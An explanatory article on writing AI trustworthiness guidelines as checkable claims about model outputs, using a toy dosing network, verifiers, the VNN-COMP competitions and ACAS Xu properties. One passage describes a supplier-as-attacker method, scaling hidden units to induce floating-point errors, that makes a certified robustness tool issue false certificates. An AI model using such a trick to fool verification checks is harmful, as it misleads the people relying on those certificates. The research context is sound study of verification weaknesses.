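# Writing guidelines for trustworthy AI as checkable claims about model outputs

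## What makes a statement about a model checkable

Governments, standards bodies and companies have published many guidelines for trustworthy AI. These describe in ordinary language how an AI model should behave: it should be safe, treat people fairly and give reliable answers. A computer cannot check these guidelines as written, but it can check an exact statement about the numbers or text a model produces, for example that the output lies between 0 and 3 for every input between 0 and 2, or that two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. A *claim* is an exact statement about a named model's outputs that a stated procedure can support or refute. A model's *specification* is the set of claims it has to meet.

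The guideline "the model never recommends an unsafe dose" is uncontroversial but cannot be checked, because its terms are undefined. "The model" might be the file on a hospital's server, last month's version of that file, or a smaller copy inside a handheld device. "Never" might cover every number a nurse could type in, including impossible ones, or only measurements that real patients produce. "Unsafe" has no number attached, and a dose that suits an adult can harm an infant. If two pharmacists disagree about a particular output, they cannot use the guideline to settle it. Someone has to decide what each term means, and most of those decisions are medical. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, finds the same fault in published principles of trustworthy AI generally, which are plentiful but have too few operational definitions precise enough to test anything against.

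### A dosing model and its compressed copy

Suppose a model takes one measurement x from a patient, on a scale from 0 to 2, and returns a dose in millilitres:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). In the dose formula 2x − ReLU(x − 1), the second term is zero up to x = 1, so the dose is 2x. Above 1, the dose is 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which rises half as fast. Measurements of 0.5, 1 and 2 give doses of 1 ml, 2 ml and 3 ml.

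The function f is a very small neural network. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), describe a neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds constants called *biases*, and passes the results through an activation function such as ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases from example data. In f, the inner layer has two units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and the output layer multiplies these by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results. Networks in practical use can have millions of weights or far more, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

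Now suppose the manufacturer compresses the model to fit a handheld device, and one weight changes on the way:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(x − 1)

The two versions agree up to x = 1 and then diverge. At x = 2, the copy recommends 3.1 ml and the original recommends 3 ml. Bollig gives this sort of replacement as one reason to want exact specifications. A hospital could safely swap a large network for a small one if it knew that the two gave the same answers on the inputs that matter.

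Many networks are *classifiers*, which compute a raw score for each category and choose the category with the highest score. The softmax function turns raw scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1 by replacing each sᵢ with e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(sⱼ). For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's *confidence*, though a confident answer can still be wrong. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these numbers unchanged, so confidence depends only on the gaps between scores.

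### The parts of a claim

Suppose a clinician decides that, for the patients in question, no dose above 3 ml is safe. One claim that goes some way towards the guideline is then that f returns between 0 and 3 ml for every measurement from 0 to 2. Its general form is:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

The *precondition* P specifies which inputs the claim covers, here 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. The *postcondition* Q specifies what must be true of the output y, here 0 ≤ y ≤ 3. An input that meets P but whose output breaks Q is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to make the claim false.

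Because of the word "implies", an input outside the precondition cannot make the claim false, whatever the model outputs. At x = 5 the formula for f gives 6 ml, twice the limit, but the claim is still true. Anyone who relies on the claim has to ensure by some other means that the model never receives such an input.

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, proposed a logic for reasoning about programs. Its basic statement has three parts: a precondition, a piece of code, and a postcondition that holds after the code has run. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, replace the code with a trained network and otherwise keep the scheme. A postcondition is harder to find for a network, however. A programmer writing a sorting program can define exactly what a sorted list is. Bollig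 gives the contrasting example of a network that recognises animals. To specify it fully, someone would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Claims about learned models therefore tend to concern properties that people can state without first solving the task, such as limits on the output or agreement with another model.

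Whether a learned model satisfies a property also depends on the data. Traditional verification checks whether a system M satisfies a property φ, written M ⊨ φ, often with a description of the surrounding environment on the left-hand side as well. In *Trustworthy AI*, Jeannette Wing (2020) proposed checking D, M ⊨ φ for learned models, where D stands for both the data available for training and testing and the unseen data that the model will meet in use. A model works only for some kinds of data, and nobody wants to prove that it behaves well on all conceivable data, so including D makes people state which kinds count. Wing also noted that the assumptions about unseen data may well be the ones used to build the model, in which case there is little reason to trust them more than the model itself. Wing suggested checking D separately with statistical methods, or starting with a description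 small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Wing also doubted that every property people want from trustworthy AI can be formalised. The precondition 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 is a crude version of D because it treats every number in the interval alike, however rarely it occurs in patients.

A claim also has to identify the model more precisely than a product name does. Most verifiers, the programs that try to prove claims or find counterexamples, read a network from a file in the ONNX exchange format. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the result applies to that file, and that most publications assume it also holds for the original network. It may not, because computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change a sum. An ONNX file does not fully record that order, and the software that runs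 it may merge layers or choose a different algorithm on different hardware. Even the 0.9 in g has no exact binary form, so the device runs a slightly different function from the one on paper.

How much rounding matters depends on who supplied the model. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a tool that certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a given distance of a chosen one. The tool's code had been formally proved correct, but only for networks that calculate without rounding. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers in the study, though only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. The search found none for ordinary test images at the usual distances. Murray then acted as an attacker who controls the weights, adding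 a million to every unit of the last inner layer and cancelling it at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors in floating point. The altered digit classifier had an accuracy of 98.33%, against 98.40% before, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. A robustness claim that ignores rounding is therefore mostly adequate for an honestly trained model, but not for one from a supplier who has a reason to cheat.

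The last two parts of a claim are the share of covered inputs that must pass and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether a given output passes. The basic form requires every input to pass, but a claim can instead require a stated share, say 99.9%, if it also fixes how to count or weight the inputs. The oracle for the dose claim is a pair of inequalities, so two people who apply it to the same number cannot disagree. If the model wrote advice to patients in English, the oracle might have to be a program that searches for certain words, a second model acting as a judge, or a pharmacist. Such a claim can still be checkable, but the result is only as reliable as the judge, so the claim has to name the judge along with the model.

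### Proof, testing and monitoring

The three ways to check a claim give different kinds of assurance. A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, including those nobody has tried. As Wing notes, this removes the need to try inputs one by one, which nobody could finish for an infinite set. The claim that f stays between 0 and 3 is easy to prove because f consists of two rising straight pieces and ends at 3.

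Testing runs the model on a sample of inputs. It can refute a claim, but it can prove one only if the sample contains every input the claim covers. For example, the compressed copy g exceeds 3 ml only for measurements above about 1.909. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.9 sees twenty passes, the last at 2.99 ml, and stops one step short of the failure. Twenty measurements drawn evenly at random from the whole range would all miss the failing inputs about 39% of the time. Testing does have the advantage that it can run on the actual device, with all its rounding. For the low-level code that carries out a network's arithmetic, Cordeiro and colleagues judge automated testing more effective at present than software verifiers, which struggle with code of that size.

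A monitor checks each output as the model produces it. For example, software in the pump might refuse any dose above 3 ml. A monitor covers only the inputs that occur in use, but it can respond to a violation by withholding the dose and alerting a nurse. The claim about g remains false, but the pump as a whole respects the limit, although it sometimes withholds a dose that a patient needs. Some claims are impractical to monitor. To check in use that g stays within 0.1 of f, the handheld device would have to run f as well, and if it could do that, there would be no reason to compress the model.

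A verifier returns one of three verdicts. *Proved* means that no counterexample exists, given the verifier's assumptions about the arithmetic. *Refuted* means that the verifier found a counterexample, such as x = 2 for g and the 3 ml limit. *Undecided* means that the program ran out of time, crashed or could not settle the question, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim. The yearly competition for these tools uses the same scheme, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, an undecided result earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is better than 15 in 16.

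Refutations are much easier to trust than proofs, because anyone can feed the counterexample to the network and look at the output. The organisers of the competition ignored the outputs that the tools had reported and recomputed them from the inputs. When two tools disagreed, Kaulen and colleagues placed the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation, since it could produce the input that caused it. A proof can't be checked by running the network on one input, and the verifiers that produce proofs are large programs tuned for speed, with bugs of their own. Proving a verifier correct is usually infeasible, so some verifiers, such as Marabou, write out a certificate of each proof for a smaller and simpler program to check.

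### Statements that are not claims about outputs

A benchmark score is a checkable claim about the inputs tested. For example, anyone with the model, the cases and the oracle can repeat the count behind "The model gave an acceptable dose in 970 of these 1,000 recorded cases." But the score covers only those 1,000 cases, and people are wrong to read it as a statement about patients in general. Sifakis uses a driving test to illustrate this. A person who passes is assumed to understand traffic rules and other drivers, whereas a machine that passes has shown only that its outputs match a competent driver's under test conditions. A proof over a whole range of inputs meets part of this objection because it does not extrapolate from a sample, but it does not cover situations that were overlooked when the precondition was written.

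Other statements concern how a model was made or what happens inside it. A statement that a developer trained the dosing model only on records from consenting patients may be true and important, but running the model can't show whether it is true. As an example involving internal properties, Sifakis describes a system that asserts that the Earth is flat. Calling this a lie would require showing that the system knows better and has a norm against saying what it knows to be false, and the sentence alone shows neither. A claim about outputs can therefore rule out the sentence, but it can't require honesty. Such claims can still cover a good deal of behaviour. On Sifakis's own account, a chatbot's racist remarks and bomb-making instructions can violate safety requirements on behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system amounts to a choice.

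The phrase "verifiable claims" also has a wider use in AI governance, which goes back to the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied the phrase to any falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. They were mainly concerned with what developers say about their systems and their own conduct. Their examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests, and they complained that such statements are often too vague for outsiders to assess. They did not expect mathematical certainty, since formal verification of machine learning was in their view still in its infancy, with most real models too large for the existing techniques. They borrowed the assurance case from safety engineering. This is a structured argument, of the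 kind that nuclear regulators ask for, in which evidence supports smaller claims that in turn support a larger one. In an assurance case for the handheld dispenser, a proof about the model's output range would be one piece of evidence, alongside evidence about the sensor that supplies x and the nurses who read the display.

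## Claims that an output stays within a range

The claim that the dosing model f returns between 0 and 3 ml is a *range claim*. It sets a lower limit a and an upper limit b for an output:

for all x, P(x) implies a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

A claim can give only one limit, as in "never above 3 ml". If a model has several inputs, the precondition usually gives an interval for each, and if it has several outputs, the claim names the one it limits. You can check the dose claim by looking at the graph of f, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with hundreds of inputs, so verifiers have to work out the limits from the weights.

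### Proving a range by hand

The simplest method is *interval propagation*, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, so the first term of f, 2·ReLU(x), lies between 0 and 4. In the second term, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second term from the first gives at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 4 − 0 = 4.

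This result proves that the dose never exceeds 5 ml, but it is too loose to prove or refute the claim of 0 to 3 ml. The calculation doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x. An output of 4 would need x = 2 in the first term and x ≤ 1 in the second.

Splitting the inputs at x = 1 fixes this, because each ReLU unit then behaves in one way throughout each half:

- From 0 to 1, the second unit returns zero, so f(x) = 2x, which runs from 0 to 2.
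- From 1 to 2, both units pass their input on, so f(x) = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which runs from 2 to 3.

Together the two halves cover every allowed input, which proves the claim. The upper half needs the algebra as well as the split. Plain interval propagation from 1 to 2 still gives an upper limit of 4, and cutting the inputs into slices of width w only lowers it to 3 + w. With slices of 0.1, a verifier could prove "at most 3.1 ml", but no number of slices would lower the limit to exactly 3.

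Many current verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For inputs from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between the lines x − 1 and x/2. Substituting the first line gives f(x) ≤ 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which is at most 3. Substituting the second gives f(x) ≥ 2x − x/2 = 1.5x, which is at least 0. Together, these bounds prove the claim without any split. The choice of line matters, since ReLU(x − 1) ≥ 0 is also true but gives an upper limit of 4 again. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its lines by numerical optimisation and splits the problem if they are still too loose. It won the 2026 yearly verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

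Disproving a false range claim takes much less work. For example, the claim that the output is at most 2.5 ml is false, because at x = 1.8, f returns 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8.

### Searching for a violation

A verifier checks the dose claim by searching for a counterexample, an x between 0 and 2 where f(x) is below 0 or above 3. If no such x exists, the claim is true. Negating the claim turns a statement about infinitely many inputs into a search for one solution to a set of equations and inequalities. Solvers for such problems existed long before neural network verification.

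The reversal is easy to get wrong. The claim holds when the solver answers "unsatisfiable", because that means no violation exists. A user who forgets to negate the claim learns only that some patient gets an acceptable dose. The exact opposite of "at most 3" is "above 3", but the basic form of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can't handle strict inequalities such as this one. If the user writes "at least 3" instead, the solver returns x = 2, where the dose is exactly 3 ml, which satisfies the claim.

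Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether an output stays within the limit. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, so the organisers could in principle have scored both a proof and a counterexample for the same claim as correct. Under the 2026 rules, Ladner and colleagues ran the network themselves and let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it satisfied the original constraints exactly.

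Searching for a violation is hard because each ReLU unit has two possible behaviours, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, a 91-digit number for 300 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method to avoid checking them all. Their verifier stores the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent with the ReLU function, and repairs them as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. They often found that after the verifier had split about 10% of the units, the bounds it had calculated determined which case applied to each of the others.

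No such shortcut is known to work every time. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of n clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true, 0 for false and 1 − C for "not C", a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

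1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds the n results, and the total reaches n only when every clause is satisfied. So the claim "the total stays below n" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The construction also has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this doesn't work, because it allows 0.5. An easy fix is to have the network subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the total for each input x. This quantity is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so any input in between keeps the total below n.

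NP-completeness helps explain why verifiers run out of time, but an "undecided" verdict doesn't mean the question has no answer. Bollig shows that a ReLU network and a claim built from linear inequalities can always be translated into a logic that has a complete decision procedure. An engineer with an undecided claim can allow more time or try a looser limit. "At most 3.1 ml" may be provable where "at most 3 ml" isn't, and a clinician can judge whether the difference matters.

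### What verifiers can decide now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, decided 1,551, so nearly half of the queries needed little more than a quick search for counterexamples and one round of limits based on straight lines.

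A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about the largest network, an image classifier, but some of them let only one pixel vary. On three traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters each, it found counterexamples to 36 of 45 queries, and no tool proved any of the queries. Most queries in the competition concern small changes to an input, but some are plain range claims. One set requires a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part to stay within an expected range, and seven tools decided all 62 queries.

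The 94% is not the chance that a verifier will settle a claim that a hospital or airline needs, because the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed easy queries or added very hard ones, and every query had a time limit. Some of the proofs may also be wrong. On a set of 200 queries about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A better test for bugs uses the 3-SAT construction to make networks for which the right answer is known in advance. Four tools answered all 100 queries in this test correctly, and SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

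### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), and scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

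According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the properties that the networks should meet. They count nine, but the original paper by Katz and colleagues defines and tests ten:

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
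| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | All proved |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
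| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Refuted |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

Only Property 1 is a range claim about a single output, and its 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 queries in the competition's version of the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The other nine properties concern the order of the scores, but a verifier can treat them as range claims about the differences between scores. For example, "clear of conflict" is not the best option if its score minus the lowest of the other four scores is above zero.

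The refutations had different causes. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, or 34 by the later count in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which found at least 23,547 violating points in one of them on a grid with three decimal places. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The property itself was therefore at fault. Property 8 exposed a fault in the network, whose advice differed from the original table, and the remedy was to retrain it. The verifier's output looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires someone who understands the aircraft.

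Whether a claim is true can depend on which networks it covers, as Property 3 shows. Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three for a previous advice of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) later reported networks that violate Properties 3 and 4. If both results are right, these must be among the three left out, where the time remaining may make "clear of conflict" reasonable advice. The competition checks Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, so some of its refutations concern claims that the 2017 paper never made.

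Even a full set of proofs would not have shown that the aircraft avoid each other, because each property covers one output at one moment, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether the system could reach them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and still found cases where the original networks let the aircraft collide. The dose claim has the same gap, since a pump that gives 3 ml every minute stays within a limit of 3 ml per dose.

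### True claims that give little assurance

A *vacuous claim* is true for a reason that gives no assurance. "Every softmax output lies between 0 and 1" is an example, because softmax guarantees this by definition for any classifier that uses it, trained or not. If a claim would still be true after the weights were replaced with random numbers, we learn nothing about this particular model by proving it. Checking the softmax claim may still reveal a bug in the software, since a program that computes e^1000 directly gets infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is not a number. The claim "the output for 'stop sign' is at least 0.9 on every image in this set" is not vacuous, because it depends on the weights.

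An output clipped to the allowed range is a less clear case. Suppose the manufacturer adds a final step that turns any dose below 0 into 0 and any dose above 3 into 3. The range claim then holds whatever the network computes, so it fails the random-weights test. It is still a real guarantee about the pump, and it is easy to verify because it depends on only a few lines of ordinary code. But it is no longer evidence about the network. If a broken network output 50 ml for every patient, the pump would give each of them 3 ml, the largest dose allowed, without any warning. A more informative claim is that the clipping step never changes the dose for inputs from 0 to 2. This is true of f but false of the compressed copy g, which exceeds 3 ml near the top of that input range.

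*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) applies a similar idea to ACAS Xu by correcting outputs that break the properties. It counts 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe, although most of the violations that Katz and colleagues had found were of Property 2, which they decided the networks were allowed to break. A correction enforces whatever the property requires, even if the people who wrote the property would no longer require it.

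A model that always returns 0 ml also satisfies the dose claim, as does one that always returns 1.5 ml. Many other models would break the claim, but satisfying it doesn't show that a model is useful. Narrower claims can rule out these constant models. For example, f satisfies the claim that the dose is at most 1 ml for measurements up to 0.5 and at least 2.5 ml for measurements from 1.5 to 2, but no constant model does. The limits can also vary with the input. For every x from 0 to 2, f(x) lies between 1.5x and 2x, which is impossible for a constant model. The competition includes claims of this form about a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway. The controller's output must stay within a margin of a linear function of its inputs.

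The hardest case is a limit that is safe for one patient and unsafe for another. Suppose the safe maximum is 0.05 ml per kilogram of body weight, or 3 ml for a 60 kg patient and 1 ml for a 20 kg child. If both have a measurement of 1, f gives both of them 2 ml, which is twice the child's maximum, even though the proof that f stays between 0 and 3 ml is correct. Changing the limits of the claim can't solve this, because f's only input is the measurement, which is the same for both patients. An upper limit of 1 ml for everyone would protect the child, but f exceeds it for every measurement above 0.5, and a model that stayed within it could give adults too little. The hospital could use f only for patients of at least 60 kg, but then the staff would have to check each patient's weight. It is better to make weight w an input to the model and require a dose of at most 0.05w. That limit is still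 linear, so the same verifiers can handle it.

### Where the numbers come from

A verifier takes the limits as given. It can check "at most 30 ml" as well as "at most 3 ml", and the looser claim would be easier to prove. Someone has to justify the number separately, and the reasons vary greatly in quality.

In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the claims limit how far its predictions may violate rules such as a generator's maximum output. A power engineer can justify those maximums by pointing to the equipment. But the proposers chose the size of the allowed violation, and the size of the changes to the input, by testing whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. Those sizes therefore depend on how the network performed, and the grid may need a stricter claim. Another benchmark uses random numbers as limits, which is fine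 for comparing verifiers but makes the proofs useless for anything else. Katz and colleagues call the 1,500 in Property 1 of ACAS Xu "a certain fixed threshold" and give no reason for the value. The threshold also doesn't determine the network's advice, which depends on which score is lowest.

Justifying a limit by the model's own behaviour is circular. Suppose an engineer runs f, sees that its output never exceeds 3 ml and then proves "at most 3 ml". The proof describes the model accurately and can help detect unwanted changes in a later version, but it is not evidence that 3 ml is safe. That evidence has to come from pharmacology, and a clinician or pharmacist has to take responsibility for it. They also have to state the assumptions behind the limit, such as the concentration of the drug, the patients it applies to and the time between doses. If the pharmacy switches to a solution of twice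 the strength, 3 ml contains twice as much of the drug, so the limit is wrong even though the proof is still valid.

The reason for a limit also determines how serious a violation is. The compressed copy g breaks the claim by giving 3.1 ml at x = 2. The extra 0.1 ml may be tolerable if harm begins at 6 ml and the clinician chose 3 ml to leave a wide margin, but not if harm begins at 3.05 ml.

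## Claims that two models agree within a tolerance

A range claim needs limits that someone can justify, but for many tasks nobody can define a good output. If a trusted model already does the task, a claim can instead require another model to agree with it. For example, an engineer who shrinks a dog-recognising network to fit on a phone can require the small network to give the same answer as the large one on every picture in some set. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) for this reason counts agreement between two networks among the properties that are comparatively easy to formalise.

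The trusted model is the *reference model*. The other model may be a *pruned* version of it, from which someone has removed units or weights, a retrained version, or a small "student" network that learned to imitate a large "teacher". The simplest claim of agreement has this form:

for all x, P(x) implies |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

Here f is the reference, g is the copy, and the *tolerance* ε is the largest difference the claim allows. A counterexample is an input covered by the claim on which the outputs differ by more than ε. The claim can be true even if the reference is wrong. For example, if f outputs twice the safe dose for a 20 kg child, a perfect copy does too.

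### Close values and equal answers

Two models that meet this claim are *ε-equivalent* on the inputs it covers. The dosing model f and its compressed copy g are ε-equivalent for measurements from 0 to 2 with ε = 0.1, because their outputs differ by 0.1·ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 0.1 in that range and reaches 0.1 at x = 2. Teuber and colleagues' informal description allows a difference of exactly ε, but the formal definition in their paper requires a difference of less than ε, which would make the claim about f and g false.

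Two models can give close values and still lead to different decisions. Suppose the pump sounds an alert for any dose above 3.05 ml. The reference f never exceeds 3 ml, so it never sets off the alert. Above x = 1 the copy gives 1.1x + 0.9, which passes 3.05 at a measurement of about 1.955, so every patient above that measurement sets off an alert. A tolerance of 0.05 would have prevented this, but only because f stays at least 0.05 ml below the threshold. If a reference can come arbitrarily close to a threshold, no tolerance above zero guarantees the same decisions.

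Classifiers have this problem wherever their two highest scores cross, because the answer changes there. Suppose the reference scores a picture 2.00 for "dog" and 1.95 for "wolf", and the copy scores it 1.97 and 1.98. No score has moved by more than 0.03, but the answer has changed from "dog" to "wolf". Conversely, a copy that adds 100 to every score always gives the same answer as the reference, although it is not ε-equivalent for any ε below 100.

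*Same-answer equivalence* therefore requires only that both classifiers give their highest score to the same category. If every score can move by up to ε, the top score can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε, so the lead can shrink by at most 2ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves this as a lemma and uses it to carry guarantees from a pruned network back to the original. So ε-equivalent classifiers give the same answer wherever the reference's lead exceeds 2ε. In the example, the lead was 0.05 and 2ε was 0.06, so the rule did not guarantee the same answer.

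Over a large set of inputs, same-answer equivalence is usually false. Pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, and the answer is most likely to flip where the reference was almost undecided. Earlier work avoided this by checking small regions around individual data points, which leaves most inputs uncovered. Teuber and colleagues propose a different restriction, *confidence-based equivalence*. It requires the same answer only where the reference has a softmax confidence of at least c:

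for all x, P(x) and confidence of f at x ≥ c together imply that f and g give the same answer

The threshold c is at least 0.5 and below 1. Only the reference's confidence matters, so the copy may give the same answer with much less confidence. This fits the purpose because people already trust the reference, but they must trust its confidence as well as its answers. If c is so high that the reference never reaches it on the covered inputs, every copy satisfies the claim, including one with random weights. Anyone who publishes such a claim should therefore also publish how often the reference reaches c on ordinary data. *SimCert* (2026) weakens the requirement in another way for compressed networks, by certifying similar behaviour only with a stated probability.

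### Following the difference through both networks

An ordinary verifier can check agreement if someone joins the two networks into one that sends x to both and subtracts their outputs. Some claim languages allow two networks in one query, so the user doesn't have to join them. Either way, agreement becomes a range claim about the difference between the outputs, but the verifier's bounds may be far too loose.

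For inputs from 0 to 2, f lies between 0 and 3, and g lies between 0 and 3.1. Based on these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 3.1 ml, with f at 0 and g at 3.1. A difference that large would require x = 0 in one model and x = 2 in the other, but the ranges don't record which input produced which output.

*Differential verification* keeps a bound on the difference itself and updates it layer by layer, as it calculates ranges for both networks:

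1. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero.
2. Where the reference multiplies a value a by the weight w₁ and the copy multiplies its own value b by w₂, the new difference is w₁a − w₂b = w₁(a − b) + (w₁ − w₂)b. The first part is the old difference, scaled by the weight. The second part is the difference that the changed weight adds. Any change in the bias adds to this.
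3. At a pair of ReLU units, the difference passes through unchanged if both inputs are certainly positive, and becomes zero if both are certainly negative. If both signs are uncertain, the method uses an approximation, based on the fact that the true difference after the ReLU lies between zero and the difference before it.
4. At the output, the verifier compares the bound with ε. If the bound is too large, it splits the set of inputs in half and starts again on each part.

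The inner layers of f and g are identical, so the difference stays at zero until the output layer. In that layer, only the weight on ReLU(x − 1) differs, and it is −1 in f and −0.9 in g. By step 2, f(x) − g(x) = −0.1·ReLU(x − 1), and since ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1, the models differ by at most 0.1.

Even without this method, a verifier can tighten the bound somewhat by using the fact that both networks receive the same input. VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, represents values as *zonotopes*. It would write x as 1 + e, with e between −1 and 1, and every later value as a linear expression in e, plus an error variable for each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative. ReLU(x − 1) becomes 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25a, where a also lies between −1 and 1. If the verifier builds such expressions for f and g and subtracts them, most of the dependence on e cancels, and the bound falls from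 3.1 to 0.55. The bound is still too loose because the verifier treats the ReLU errors of the two networks as independent, when here they are identical. Following the difference directly removes this excess and gives 0.1 again.

For two networks this small, a single split at x = 1 would also have worked. For larger ones, splitting soon takes too much computation. In one of Teuber and colleagues' tests, the tool found a proof in 300 seconds by following the difference. Without doing so, it made four times as many splits in 10 minutes and covered only 19% of the inputs.

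No method makes every case of agreement easy to prove, because range claims are a special case and are already hard. Saying that f stays between 0 and 3 is the same as saying that f stays within 1.5 of a model that always returns 1.5. Proving ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so deciding whether a disagreement exists is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a range claim is violated. Teuber and colleagues proved that same-answer equivalence is also coNP-complete, which had been an open question, and that confidence-based equivalence is at least as hard.

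### From confidence to a lead in the scores

Confidence-based equivalence brings softmax into the precondition, and the linear solvers inside most verifiers can't handle exponentials. Teuber and colleagues replace the condition with a linear one. Suppose category i has a confidence of at least c:

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)) ≥ c

Multiplying by the denominator and moving every term with e^(sᵢ) to the left gives (1 − c)·e^(sᵢ) ≥ c times the sum of the other exponentials. All of these are positive, so the left-hand side is also at least c·e^(sⱼ) for any single rival j. Taking logarithms gives:

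sᵢ − sⱼ ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)) for every other category j

At c = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2, so a classifier that is 90% confident scores its answer at least that far above every other category. If ε = 1, then by the 2ε rule two classifiers give the same answer wherever the reference's lead is above 2. By the same bound, this includes every input on which the reference's confidence is above about 0.88.

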